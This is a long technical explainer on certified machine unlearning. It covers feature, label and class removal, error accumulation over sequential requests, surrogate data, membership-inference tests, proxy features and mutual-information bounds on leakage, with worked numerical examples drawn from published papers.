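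The other neural network was an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. Warnecke and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, then used label unlearning to restore the correct labels. The clean model was 87 per cent accurate, and the wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 10 per cent on average.

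The first- and second-order updates and fine-tuning all came close to the original accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels, but none of them could repair the model adequately with 10,000. The number of wrong labels made no difference to sharding, because every part of the data contained some and had to be retrained on anyway, but sharding had the lowest accuracy in this test. Retraining took over 15 minutes, the second-order update 20.8 seconds, and the first-order update and fine-tuning about 10 seconds each.

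Accuracy is a reasonable measure if the aim is to repair the classifier, but it is weak evidence that the wrong labels have no influence left. Fine-tuning also kept the text model accurate while the telephone number was still in it. The updates changed only the last layers of the image classifier, so any effect the wrong labels had on the earlier layers remained.

### When the columns belong to different organisations

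In vertical federated learning, organisations such as a bank, a retailer and an insurer hold different columns about the same customers and train a model together without sharing the columns. Each party has its own part of the model, which turns its columns into a score for each class, and the party that holds the labels adds up the scores to make a prediction. If the retailer withdraws, the others have to unlearn all its columns at once.

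Wang and Wang prove that subtracting the retailer's scores leaves the model measurably different from a retrained one unless the other parties' weights change too. They limit the fine-tuning of those weights to 50 passes over the data, while retraining took 129 to 400.

In a test on census data, 16 parties held 108 columns and the party with 27 of them withdrew. Logistic regression was 84.6 per cent accurate after unlearning and 85.3 per cent after retraining. The largest gap was on the small diabetes dataset, where a neural network reached 63.6 per cent after unlearning and 74.0 per cent after retraining. If some parties are offline for part of the process, the method estimates their contribution from the parties that are online. With 12 of the 16 parties online, accuracy on the census data was as good as with all of them, but with 3 it fell to 81.3 per cent.

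Certification would reduce accuracy much more than these results suggest. Wang and Wang use the first-order bound, which grows with the number of affected rows, and withdrawing a party changes nearly every row. The census data have about 39,000 training rows. If ε = 1, δ = 0.01 and the other constants in the bound are 1, the noise in each weight would need a standard deviation of about 120,000. In logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, each row contributes at most 1 to the gradient, so all the rows together contribute at most 39,000, and the noise would outweigh the data. Wang and Wang give no ε, δ or noise level for their tests, and the reported accuracies are very unlikely to come from models with this much noise.

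### When the rows are connected

In a social network, a model often predicts something about a person from the features of their friends as well as their own. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) extends certified unlearning to such data. It covers removing a person's features, a link between two people, or a person with all their links.

Some certified unlearning methods for graph data work with models that repeatedly average each person's features with those of their neighbours and then train a linear classifier on the result. The averaging has no trained weights, so the loss stays convex and the usual proof strategy still works. But one request affects many rows of the classifier's input. If someone has 50 friends, erasing their age changes the averaged input for 51 people after one round of averaging, and for friends of friends after two. The bound has to allow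 for all these changes, so the guarantee tends to be weaker for people with many connections.

### When requests keep coming

The residual bounds of successive requests add up under Warnecke and colleagues' updates, as they do in record removal. If the company set its noise level for one request that changes 60 features, a second request of the same size can push the total over the limit.

The errors accumulate because each update uses only the gradients of the affected rows. These would equal the full gradient if the previous model were an exact minimum, but after the first update the model is no longer exact. Each update leaves out the residual, so no later update removes it.

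A company that computes the gradient over all remaining rows can correct old errors while handling a new request. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study this approach for deleting single records one after another in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. After each Newton step, they check the length of the full gradient. If it is still too large after a set number of steps, they switch to a slower method until it is small enough. They then add noise and publish the model.

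The number of Newton steps depends on two choices. The company may keep the precise weights secretly for the next update, or it may have to discard them and continue from the noisy published model. And the certificate may cover each published model separately, or the whole series for an observer who collects them all. Shang and colleagues prove that these numbers of steps per deletion are enough:

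| What the company keeps | Certificate for each model | Certificate for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| The precise weights | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published model | 2 | 3 |

Covering the whole series of deletions at the same precision also takes more noise. The noise grows with the square root of the number of deletions, so 300 deletions need about 17 times as much as one.

Shang and colleagues tested logistic regression on artificial data with 1,200 records and 300 weights, deleting 300 records one at a time. They kept only the published model and aimed for a certificate covering the whole series of deletions. At the last deletion, the starting model's distance from the retrained model was on average about 3,300 times their tolerance. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times the tolerance, and the full procedure brought it well within the tolerance. Most certified methods take a single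 step per request, which would have failed here. In a separate test on less evenly scaled data, ordinary gradient descent needed more than 100 times as much computation to reach the same precision.

These results don't transfer directly to features. The proof relies on each deletion moving the solution only slightly, but revoking a column can change thousands of rows at once. The proof also assumes normally distributed features and a deletion order fixed in advance, whereas people may ask for deletion because of something they saw in a published model.

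### Without the original data

Checking the full gradient, computing a new Hessian and retraining all require the training data, which the company may have had to delete. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing data with a surrogate dataset, such as similar public data. The person who wants to be forgotten supplies their own records.

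Those records are enough to compute the gradient for a Newton step, but not the Hessian. Suppose the original data had n records and the request covers m of them. Let H_S be the average Hessian on the surrogate data and H_U the average on the deleted records. The estimate for the remaining data is

(n·H_S − m·H_U) / (n − m)

The noise then has to cover both the usual error of a Newton step and the error from the difference between surrogate and original data. Basaran and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, a logistic model might be trained on 10,000 records, with a penalty of 0.01 on the average loss and 10 records to delete. If the gradients have length at most 1, the bound on the distance to the retrained weights is about 0.2 when the distributions are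 identical. A total variation distance of 0.1 raises the bound to about 0.75, and the noise grows in proportion.

The company can't measure this distance because it no longer has the original data, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model. They compare the trained model's predictions with those of a second model trained on the surrogate data. They also use the trained model to generate inputs that resemble its training data, and train another network to tell these apart from the surrogate inputs.

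They acknowledge that using an estimated distance weakens the guarantee. The error may also tend to be in the unsafe direction. The last step uses a formula whose exact value is the maximum over all possible functions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Apart from sampling error, the result is therefore too low, so the method adds too little noise.

The other constants are also a problem. Basaran and colleagues usually delete 10 per cent of the data. For deletions of that size, their theorem requires the largest possible curvature to be at most ten times the smallest. With their penalty of 0.01, it can be 26 times the smallest even for binary logistic regression on feature vectors of length 1. They tune these constants for each experiment and note that the certification may then be only approximate.

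The unlearned models were nearly as accurate as retrained ones. In one CIFAR-10 test with a linear classifier, accuracy was 76.1 per cent after unlearning with surrogate data, 76.4 per cent after unlearning with the original data and 76.2 per cent after retraining. For features, though, the approach only helps with small corrections. Someone can resubmit their own row, but to revoke a gender column the company needs the old values in almost every row, which it has deleted.

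### Requests designed to be expensive

Marchant and colleagues describe an attack in which a user submits data in order to delete it later and force retraining. The most damaging examples are those that strongly influence the weights where the curvature changes quickly, because deleting them leaves an unusually large residual.

Requests to remove a feature may be easier to abuse. If an attacker can send emails to a spam filter that learns from them, they can put the same name into thousands of messages and then ask for the name to be removed. They don't have to design each message carefully, because the attack relies on the number of affected rows. The company can make this harder by capping how many rows one person contributes, or by using a stronger penalty so that each row matters less.

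## What is certified when a whole class is unlearned?

Unlearning a class means deleting every training example that has its label. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) treats this as a special case of ordinary deletion, so the definition of a certificate stays the same. If the hiring company abolishes the "refer" outcome, the reference model is one retrained only on the applicants the company interviewed or rejected.

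Label unlearning would instead keep the referred applicants and give each a new decision, so the model would still learn from their test scores and experience.

The company could also switch off the "refer" output and rescale the other two probabilities. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60 per cent chance of referral, 30 per cent of an interview and 10 per cent of rejection. Without the "refer" output, the chances of an interview and rejection become 75 and 25 per cent. But the weights that produce these numbers were still trained on all three outcomes. A model retrained without the referred applicants might give this applicant 95 and 5 per cent, or 50 and 50.

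### How much noise does a whole class need?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so unlearning one class deletes 5,000 of them. Guo and colleagues bound the gradient residual after a single Newton step that deletes m of n examples by

4γC²m² / (λ₀²(n − m))

Here C caps the gradient of the loss on one example, γ caps how fast the loss's curvature changes, and λ₀ is the strength of the penalty per example. As with feature changes, splitting the request into one step per example helps, because the bound then grows only roughly in proportion to m.

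For logistic regression on feature vectors of length at most 1, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With λ₀ = 0.1, the bounds are as follows:

| Deleted images | No update | One Newton step | One step per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 505 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 55,600 | 10.5 |

Beyond about 980 images, the single step has a worse guarantee than no update. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the noise for each weight must be about 4.4 times the bound. With one step per image, that is 46, which shifts each trained weight by roughly 0.01 at most. With the single step, it is about 244,000, which could shift each weight by almost 50. Without noise, the whole weight vector would have a length of at most 10.

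These are worst-case figures, but a class is also an unfavourable group to delete. At the trained weights, the gradients of all the examples and the penalty add up to zero, so the gradients of 5,000 randomly chosen images largely cancel out, but those of 5,000 automobiles may not. In a classifier that separates trucks from everything else, most automobiles push the weights in the same direction, against the features that automobiles share with trucks.

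For a ten-class problem, Guo and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. Unlearning automobiles makes one of these redundant, but the other nine may all have used automobiles as negative examples. Their ε values add up, so guaranteeing ε = 1 for the whole system leaves 1/9 for each classifier and requires nine times the noise.

Removing images one at a time keeps the noise low but takes too long. Guo and colleagues tested a scene classifier on a million images, with 100,000 in each of ten classes. One removal took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds, so retraining is faster beyond about 260 separate removals. Deleting a whole class one image at a time would take over 13 hours. It would also exceed the limit of just over 10,000 removals that the added noise covered, and that noise had already lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

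That certificate covers only the final linear layer. Unlearning doesn't change the earlier layers, which came from a network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. This is reasonable if the request is to remove particular images that the network was never trained on, but if the request is to remove a whole class, the Instagram photographs may contain many examples of it.

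Guo and colleagues also consider training the earlier layers with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee for a group of records weakens at least in proportion to the group's size. To guarantee ε = 1 for a class of 5,000 records, the company would need about ε = 0.0002 for each record, and the network would then learn almost nothing.

### What does a retrained network do with the missing class?

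A network trained without automobiles still gives some answer when shown one. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it classified most automobile images as trucks. They found similar patterns for the other classes. An unlearned network that spreads its guesses evenly over the nine remaining classes therefore doesn't behave like a retrained one, even though both have zero accuracy on automobiles.

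Their test for this difference has four steps:

1. Retrain several networks without the class. The main experiments use three.
2. For each remaining class, such as trucks, take the network's raw score for "truck" on every test image of the remaining classes. Train a simple classifier to tell trucks from other images by this one number.
3. Apply the classifier to the automobiles and count how many it accepts as trucks. The remaining class with the highest count is the nearest neighbour of the missing class.
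4. Repeat the second and third steps with the unlearned network for that neighbour, and compare the two percentages.

They call this a class membership inference attack, because someone who has only the unlearned network and the name of a class can use it to find out whether the class was in the training data. The percentages are the share of forgotten images that pass for the neighbouring class, so the best result is the one closest to retraining:

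| Method | Automobiles that pass for trucks | Handwritten 8s that pass for 3s | Beavers that pass for shrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining classes | 77% | 59% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning with random labels for the forgotten class | 35% | 46% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent on the forgotten class | 17% | 19% | 14% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 7% | 7% | 7% |
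| Tilted reweighting | 84% | 71% | 71% |

The usual measures would miss most of these differences. Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, SalUn had zero accuracy on the forgotten class, 92 per cent on the others, and 96 out of 100 on a standard membership test. On the new test, fine-tuning came closer to retraining, but its accuracy on the remaining classes was only 86 per cent, against 95 per cent after retraining.

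An attacker doesn't need the original training data. In another experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original network on one part of CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the other part to train a single comparison network. By this measure, the comparison network classed 83 per cent of automobiles as trucks, while SalUn's network classed only 2 per cent as trucks.

### Reweighting the outputs

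Tilted reweighting, the method that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose, trains the network to imitate the retrained one's mistakes. For each image of the forgotten class, it first removes that class from the original network's output and rescales the rest:

p̃(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(forgotten class))

Suppose the original network gives a photograph of an automobile probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.05 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.02 for everything else. The rescaled values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This is the same as switching off the output, and it puts too little weight on trucks. The second step corrects for this by multiplying each probability by a factor that depends on the similarity s(y) between class y and the forgotten one:

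q(y) ∝ p̃(y) · exp(β s(y))

If the factor for trucks is 1.4 times that of the other classes, the probability for trucks rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. The similarities come from the weights of the original network's output layer, where the vectors for automobile and truck point in nearly the same direction. The number β sets the strength of the tilt. The method then fine-tunes the network for ten passes over the data, using the true labels for the remaining classes and q as the target for the forgotten one.

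With β = 0, which skips the tilt, only 47 per cent of automobiles were classified as trucks. The share rose to about 82 per cent with the default of β = 10 and to 99 per cent with β = 20. The retrained network's figure was 90 per cent, so β = 20 overshoots it by about as much as the default falls short, though Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the β = 20 result as stronger protection. Accuracy on the remaining classes also dropped to 78 per cent with β = 20.

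The method has no certificate, and the published results suggest that it wouldn't qualify for one with a small ε. For automobiles, the percentage was 90.1 for retrained networks (standard deviation 1.0) and 83.6 after reweighting (standard deviation 1.5). If these spreads are typical, an attacker using a threshold of 87 per cent could almost always tell the two kinds of network apart. The averages over all ten classes are closer, at 95.3 and 95.8 per cent, but the percentages vary widely between classes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

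A stronger membership test gives similar results. An attacker sees a network's prediction and guesses whether the network was unlearned or retrained. Random guesses would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a certificate with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ would limit any attacker to about 52.5 per cent. The attacker was right 71 per cent of the time after tilted reweighting, 68 per cent after a lighter version that updates only two randomly chosen layers, 72 per cent after the best earlier method, and 97.5 per cent after SalUn. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report narrowing the gap to retraining by 19 per cent on this test and 46 per cent on their own, but the 19 per cent applies to the lighter version. The full version narrowed the gap by only about 4 per cent. The attack was developed on just three networks of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance.

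Errors also build up over several requests. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues unlearned classes of CIFAR-100 one after another, the average share of forgotten images that passed for their neighbouring class fell from 96 per cent after one class to 87 per cent after ten. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 77 to 73 per cent.

### Do altered images contradict a certificate?

To compare how readily unlearned and retrained networks recognise slightly altered versions of forgotten images, Hsu and colleagues add random noise to each image 100 times. They call the resulting ratio residual knowledge:

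residual knowledge = (altered copies that the unlearned network recognises) / (altered copies that the retrained network recognises)

A value above 1 means the unlearned network recognises more of the deleted images than the retrained network does. In the main CIFAR-10 test, Hsu and colleagues deleted 2,000 of the 4,000 airplane images in the training set. The retrained network still recognised about 90 per cent of the deleted images, because it had learned what airplanes look like from the other half. The test therefore measures recognition beyond what the remaining airplane images can explain.

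Fine-tuning on the remaining images left the ratio nearly as high as in the original network. Some methods that directly target the forgotten images pushed the ratio below 1 even without added noise, which means they had damaged the network's general ability to recognise airplanes. Hsu and colleagues propose a method that fine-tunes on the remaining images while making the network worse at recognising noisy copies of the forgotten ones. It kept the ratio near 1 for small amounts of noise and below 1 for larger amounts. They consider a value below 1 more tolerable, but a certificate limits differences in both directions.

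None of these results contradicts a certificate, because none of the networks had one covering all its layers. In a smaller test, Hsu and colleagues included the Newton update of Guo and colleagues, but applied it only to the final layer. The reference network in that test had also been pre-trained on all of CIFAR-10, including the images that should have been excluded from its training.

A valid certificate would cover noisy images too, because it holds for anything computed from the network. But it doesn't force individual networks to agree, and even two retrained networks can disagree. Suppose half of all retrained networks recognise 50 noisy copies of an image and the other half recognise all 100. If we pick two of these networks at random and divide one count by the other, we get 0.5 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.125. So the average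 can exceed 1 even when unlearning is perfect. Hsu and colleagues set the value for retraining to exactly 1, which amounts to comparing a network with itself. Comparing separately retrained networks would show how much of the excess over 1 is due to chance.

Hsu and colleagues' proof that certified models must disagree near the forgotten images also has a flaw. The proof starts from a correct lemma. For (ε, δ)-indistinguishable procedures, the chance of drawing a model whose probabilities under the two procedures differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). The later steps treat this upper bound as the actual chance. Exact unlearning is a counterexample because it meets the definition for every ε and δ, but the two probabilities never differ.

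The geometric part of the argument still holds. If two models disagree on at least half the points on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to one where they disagree. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these are scaled so that each image has length 1, at least 98 per cent of the points on the sphere lie within 0.05 of a disagreement. But nearly all of these points are static. Real photographs make up a tiny part of the sphere and could all lie farther than that from any disagreement.

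When a whole class is unlearned, the ratio can be undefined. A network retrained without automobiles and without an output for them never predicts "automobile", so computing the ratio would require dividing by zero. If the unlearned network also lacks that output, neither network can label anything an automobile, even if the unlearned network's earlier layers retain information about automobiles.

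### Could someone teach the network the class again?

A perfect class certificate would guarantee that the network is equivalent to one trained without any images labelled "automobile". Such a network would probably still have internal features that respond to wheels and windscreens, because these help it recognise trucks. Someone could freeze those features, add a new output for automobiles, and train only the output layer on a few labelled photographs.

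The certificate doesn't prevent someone from reteaching the network the class with new photographs. The guarantee also applies to the retaught network, because it is computed from the unlearned network and those photographs. If ten photographs are usually enough to teach a retrained network to recognise automobiles, they are usually enough for the certified one too.

The number of labelled photographs needed to tell the two classes apart depends on how far apart the network's features place them. Suppose the network describes each image by 512 numbers, all with the same random spread within a class, and the average automobile is four standard deviations from the average truck. The network may still classify every automobile as a truck, because it has no other suitable output. If the average truck is already known and the dividing line is well placed, five labelled automobiles would be enough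 to tell the two classes apart about 77 per cent of the time, and fifty would raise this to 94 per cent. If the two averages coincided, this method would do no better than chance however many examples it used.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues provide indirect evidence about real networks. They plotted each network's activations just before the output layer for test images. Automobile images formed a separate cluster in the original network and merged with the trucks in the retrained one. After SalUn they remained fairly separate, although the network no longer classified any of them as automobiles. This suggests that automobiles would be easier to teach again after SalUn than after retraining. But the plots compress hundreds of dimensions into two, which can hide a direction that separates the classes.

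Hsu and colleagues measured relearning directly, but after deleting only half of the airplane class. They counted the passes of further training a network needed to bring its loss on the deleted images within 5 per cent of the original network's. The retrained network needed about 17. A network unlearned with another method needed only one, although that method had come almost as close to retraining as their own on the accuracy measures. Relearning can therefore reveal traces that accuracy misses. But the retrained network had already been trained on the remaining airplanes, and the further training used the deleted images themselves. The result shows how quickly a network can fit particular images again, which may differ from how quickly it can learn a class it has never seen.

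A new output layer on frozen features can work well. Guo and colleagues' scene classifier reached 88.6 per cent accuracy this way before they added any noise. However, they trained it on 100,000 images per class, and the earlier layers may have learned about similar scenes from Instagram.

One could test this directly by training a network without automobiles, freezing it, and fitting a new output layer to one, five or fifty automobile examples. Running the same test on the original network and on an untrained one would show how much of the result comes from having seen automobiles and how much from features learned on other classes. If the retrained network learned the class from few examples, a certified one would have to as well, and the company would need some other guarantee to prevent it.

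## What if other features carry the same information?

In 2014 Amazon built a recruitment tool that learned to favour men, because most of its training data came from men. Removing explicit references to gender didn't help, because other details, such as attendance at an all-female college, still revealed it. Amazon gave up on the tool. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use this case to argue that dropping a column from the data is not enough. A remaining feature that partly or wholly reveals the removed one is called a proxy.

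### A perfect certificate with a perfect proxy

Take ten people, five with s = 1 and five with s = 0. The outcome that the model has to predict equals s, and a second feature p is a copy of s. The loss on each person is half the squared error, and the penalty is ½‖θ‖². Because the two features always agree, training gives them the same weight a. The people with s = 0 have only zeros, so they add nothing to the loss, which is

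(5/2)(2a − 1)² + a²

This is smallest at a = 5/11. The model predicts 10/11, or 0.91, for people with s = 1, and 0 for the others.

Now the company revokes s. Retraining leaves one weight b, on p, and minimises

(5/2)(b − 1)² + ½b²

The minimum is at b = 5/6, so the prediction for people with s = 1 falls only to 0.83. Even this small drop comes from the penalty, which is lower when the same total is split between two weights.

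As in the earlier two-feature example, a Newton step with the corrected Hessian reaches the retrained model exactly, so the certificate holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But anyone who sees a person's prediction can still tell their s. Adding noise to the weights wouldn't hide s either, because changing the weight on p moves all five non-zero predictions together and leaves the other five at zero.

Most real proxies are imperfect. If p disagreed with s for one person in each group, the retrained model would predict 0.67 when p = 1 and 0 when p = 0. An observer could then infer s correctly for eight of the ten people.

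### How much influence survives in real data?

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) estimates how strongly a retrained model still responds to a feature it no longer receives. The method sets the removed feature to two different values for each person, recomputes the features that depend on it while keeping that person's deviation from the usual pattern, and records how much the prediction changes. The feature's influence is the average size of this change. In the ten-person example, if s determines p, switching s changes the prediction by 0.91 before unlearning and by 0.83 afterwards, so 92 per cent of the influence remains.

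On census data, which also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, a model that predicted income kept an estimated 94 per cent of the influence of sex after retraining without that column. The figure for education was 32 per cent. On two benchmark networks with known causal structure, 84 and 93 per cent of the target feature's influence remained. Standard attribution tests, which check how predictions depend on the removed input itself, gave zero for all these retrained models.

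The census estimates depend on an assumed causal order in which demographic features come first and can affect education, family status and employment. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the 94 per cent estimate is less certain than the benchmark figures.

The company could revoke the proxies too. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) does this, choosing which features to unlearn by their correlation with the sensitive attribute. But there can be many proxies. When Mazhar and Galhotra removed both education and its strongest proxy, occupation, the surviving influence fell only from 32 to 27 per cent.

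### Limiting information instead of matching a retrained model

Xu and Strohmer, who revised their paper in 2026, start from a different principle for features: nobody should be able to infer more about the unwanted feature Z from a model's outputs than they knew beforehand. Let S be whatever the company releases, such as a prediction, an internal representation or a transformed dataset. Mutual information measures how much S reveals about Z:

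I(S; Z) = Σ Pr[S = u, Z = z] · ln( Pr[S = u, Z = z] / (Pr[S = u] · Pr[Z = z]) )

The sum runs over every pair of an output u and a feature value z. It is zero exactly when S and Z are independent. If Z has two equally common values, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the ten-person example, where Z is the feature s and S is the prediction, the mutual information is 0.69 before unlearning and still 0.69 after a perfect revocation. With the imperfect proxy, it is 0.19.

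To trade this leakage against usefulness, Xu and Strohmer train the model to minimise

(1 − w) · C(Y; S, Z) + w · I(S; Z)

where C is the cost of predicting the target Y badly. The weight w, which they write as λ, runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0 the company cares only about prediction, and larger values put more pressure on the leakage.

They measure how well the output predicts Y within each group of people who share a value of Z, then average over the groups. If they measured this across everyone at once, the prediction term could reward some of the leakage that the other term penalises. For example, when men and women have different outcomes, an output that reveals gender also predicts the outcome better.

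This choice can also make a useless output look good. One of their loss functions is based on how much S and Z together reveal about Y, so it measures how useful S is to someone who already knows Z. In the ten-person example, Z alone determines Y, so an output S that is the same for everyone gets a perfect score, even though a user who sees only S learns nothing about Y.

### What does a small amount of leakage guarantee?

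Suppose I(S; Z) is 0.005 and half of the applicants are women. An observer who guesses gender from the output can then be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, whatever method they use. The same limit applies to guesses from anything the observer computes from the output, since processing can't add information about Z.

This is an average, and individual outputs may reveal more. For a feature with two equally common values, Xu and Strohmer's argument gives a bound on how often this happens. After seeing S, the odds between the two values stay within a factor e^ε of even with probability at least

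1 − √(2 · I(S; Z)) / tanh(ε/2)

The proof is for a label that marks where a data point came from, but it uses only the fact that the label has two equally likely values. With a leakage of 0.005 and ε = 1, up to 22 per cent of outputs could shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.7. To keep the odds within the much tighter range for ε = 0.1 for at least 99 per cent of outputs, the company needs a leakage below about 0.00000012.

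Small groups get less protection. If a group is a share q of the population, the total variation distance between its outputs and everyone's outputs is at most √(I(S; Z)/(2q)), where I(S; Z) is the leakage. At a leakage of 0.005, this bound is 0.07 for a group that is half of the population and 0.5 for a group that is 1 per cent. A company that interviews half of all applicants could interview only 10 per cent of the smaller group and still have a leakage of about 0.004.

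### Moving the groups together

Full independence requires the output to have the same distribution for every value of Z. Suppose three men scored 60, 70 and 80 on a test and three women scored 50, 60 and 70. The company can pair them by rank and give both members of each pair their average score. The men then have 55, 65 and 75, and so do the women. The new score carries no information about gender, but the order within each gender is unchanged.

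The result is a Wasserstein barycentre. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one into the other. The barycentre is the common distribution that minimises the average of this quantity over all the groups, weighted by their size. With many columns there is no simple ranking, but the same principle applies.

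For continuous data, Xu and Strohmer prove that this solution is optimal for several measures of usefulness and for any target Y. Someone who knows a person's gender and new score can work out the original score, so the change destroys no other information. The company can therefore transform its data once and use it for many tasks.

The word "optimal" again assumes that the user knows Z. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for both genders, but a recording error has reversed the scale for women. The recorded scores are already independent of gender, so the barycentre leaves them unchanged. Someone who knows an applicant's gender can undo the error. A corrected column would be far more useful to everyone else, and just as independent of gender.

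Another practical drawback of the transformation is that the company has to know a new applicant's gender to decide how to move their score. Feature revocation lets the company stop collecting that information.

### What did the experiments find?

Xu and Strohmer tested the penalty on four tabular datasets that are common in this field. They trained a small two-layer network for 60 passes over the data, repeated this on five splits, and chose the settings using separate validation data. They plot the trade-off between accuracy and leakage as curves but don't state the accuracies, so they give no figure for how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in leakage.

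They tried the barycentre on CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, and removed either smiling or gender. Computing an exact barycentre is infeasible for images, so they trained a network to approximate the mapping that turns, say, smiling faces into non-smiling ones with the least overall change. They then averaged each original photograph with its transformed version, pixel by pixel, because the barycentre of two equally weighted groups lies halfway between them.

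In the example pictures, the smile or the signs of gender are weaker, while lighting, pose and individual facial traits mostly remain. This is modest evidence for independence. The pictures show only one group's faces, moved halfway, and full unlearning also needs a matching transformation for the other group. A picture that looks neutral to a person may still contain small pixel patterns that a classifier can use. Training a new classifier to recover the attribute from the blended images of both groups would be a stronger test. Xu and Strohmer note that distance between pixels is an imperfect measure of how different two faces are.

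### How do the two guarantees compare?

| | Match with retraining | Independence from Z |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Unlearned models with retrained models | One model's outputs across the values of Z |
| What a checker needs | The training data, the loss and the noise settings | A sample of outputs with the matching values of Z |
| Correct decisions in the ten-person example | 10 | 5 |
| Correct guesses of s from the output | 10 | 5 |

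The last two rows assume a cut-off of 0.5 for the retrained model. The barycentre replaces each person's p with 0.5, so everyone gets the same prediction and half of the decisions are wrong.

An outside auditor who has only a model's outputs can't verify that the model matches a retrained one. Xu and Strohmer add that a dishonest company could generate outputs that pass such a comparison without having removed anything. An auditor can estimate independence from a sample of outputs, but the result applies only to the population the sample came from. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a retrained model in which the removed feature's influences through different routes nearly cancelled out. A small change in the population can upset that balance, and the feature then affects the overall results again.

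### Is independence too much to ask?

Independence between a decision and a protected feature is also a well-known definition of fairness, called statistical parity. It requires the hiring company to interview the same share of men as of women. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the decisions that the company wants to predict are positive for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Whatever common rate the model uses, at least 10 per cent of its decisions will be wrong, even with perfect information about every applicant. For equally large groups, the minimum error is half the gap between their rates.

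The main objection to full independence is that it removes legitimate signal along with the unwanted feature. If the men in a company's data have more years of experience, the company has to even out the effect of experience on its decisions, even when experience matters for the job.

Mazhar and Galhotra make a related objection to tests based on association. A model might ignore smoking and everything that smoking affects, but use age, which influences whether people smoke. Its outputs would be correlated with smoking, although changing whether someone smokes wouldn't change the model's prediction for them. On one benchmark network, Mazhar and Galhotra built 15 models that used neither the target feature nor anything downstream of it. A test for statistical parity still flagged 40 per cent of them, and an attack that guesses the feature from the predictions flagged 33 per cent.

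Whether these are false alarms depends on the goal. If a company wants to stop readers of its risk scores from inferring who smokes, the cause of the correlation doesn't matter, and those models do leak. If it wants its decisions not to respond to smoking, the causal test fits better, though it requires a causal graph that others may dispute. If someone has withdrawn permission to use a column, matching a model retrained without that column may be enough.

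A weaker fairness rule, equalised odds, lets the groups have different interview rates as long as people with the same true outcome face the same error rates in each group. This preserves more accuracy, but Xu and Strohmer reject it as a definition of unlearning because the output can still reveal Z. In the ten-person example, a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds and reveals everyone's s.

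### Can a sample show that the leakage is small?

All these bounds use the true mutual information in the population, which the company has to estimate from a sample. For outputs with many possible values, this is impossible without further assumptions. For example, a model's predictions could take ten billion equally likely values, half of which, chosen at random, occur only for women and the rest only for men. Anyone with the list of values can tell each person's gender, so the leakage is 0.69. But in a sample of 10,000 people, the chance that any two share a value is only about 0.5 per cent, and without repeats the sample can't be distinguished from one with no leakage. Ordinary networks are unlikely to behave like this, but a certificate has to rule it out.

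Many practical estimators compute a lower bound on mutual information, often with a second neural network. A low result may therefore mean either that little information is present or that the estimator missed it. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no lower bound that is reliable for every distribution can grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of this result in which a reliable lower bound from 10,000 samples can almost never exceed ln 10,000, or about 9.2. This limit doesn't matter for gender, where the leakage can't exceed 0.69, but if Z is something like a long text, the true leakage could be 50 and the bound would still be no higher than about 9.

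Xu and Strohmer used a simpler estimate in an experiment on deleting images of the handwritten digit 3. They compared the average class probabilities for the retained data with those for a mixture that included the deleted images. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for the full mutual information. The same estimate could miss a complete leak of gender. If every woman gets a score of 0.5, and half of the men get 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the averages are equal but each score reveals the person's gender.

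Reliable upper bounds are possible when S and Z have only a few values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives intervals for this case and the number of samples they need. For example, the hiring company could release only its yes-or-no decisions. With random samples of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, it can estimate both interview rates to within about 2.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If the two rates are equal in the sample, the true gap is at most about 4.2 points, though this bound does not cover the scores behind the decisions.

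Even for yes-or-no decisions, the strictest targets need far more data. If the decisions are independent of gender, chance differences in a sample of 10,000 applicants still produce an average estimate of about 0.00005. That is roughly 400 times the limit of 0.00000012 needed to keep the odds close to even for 99 per cent of outputs. Reducing that average to the limit would take about four million applicants.

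## Can a concept be erased from internal representations with a guarantee?

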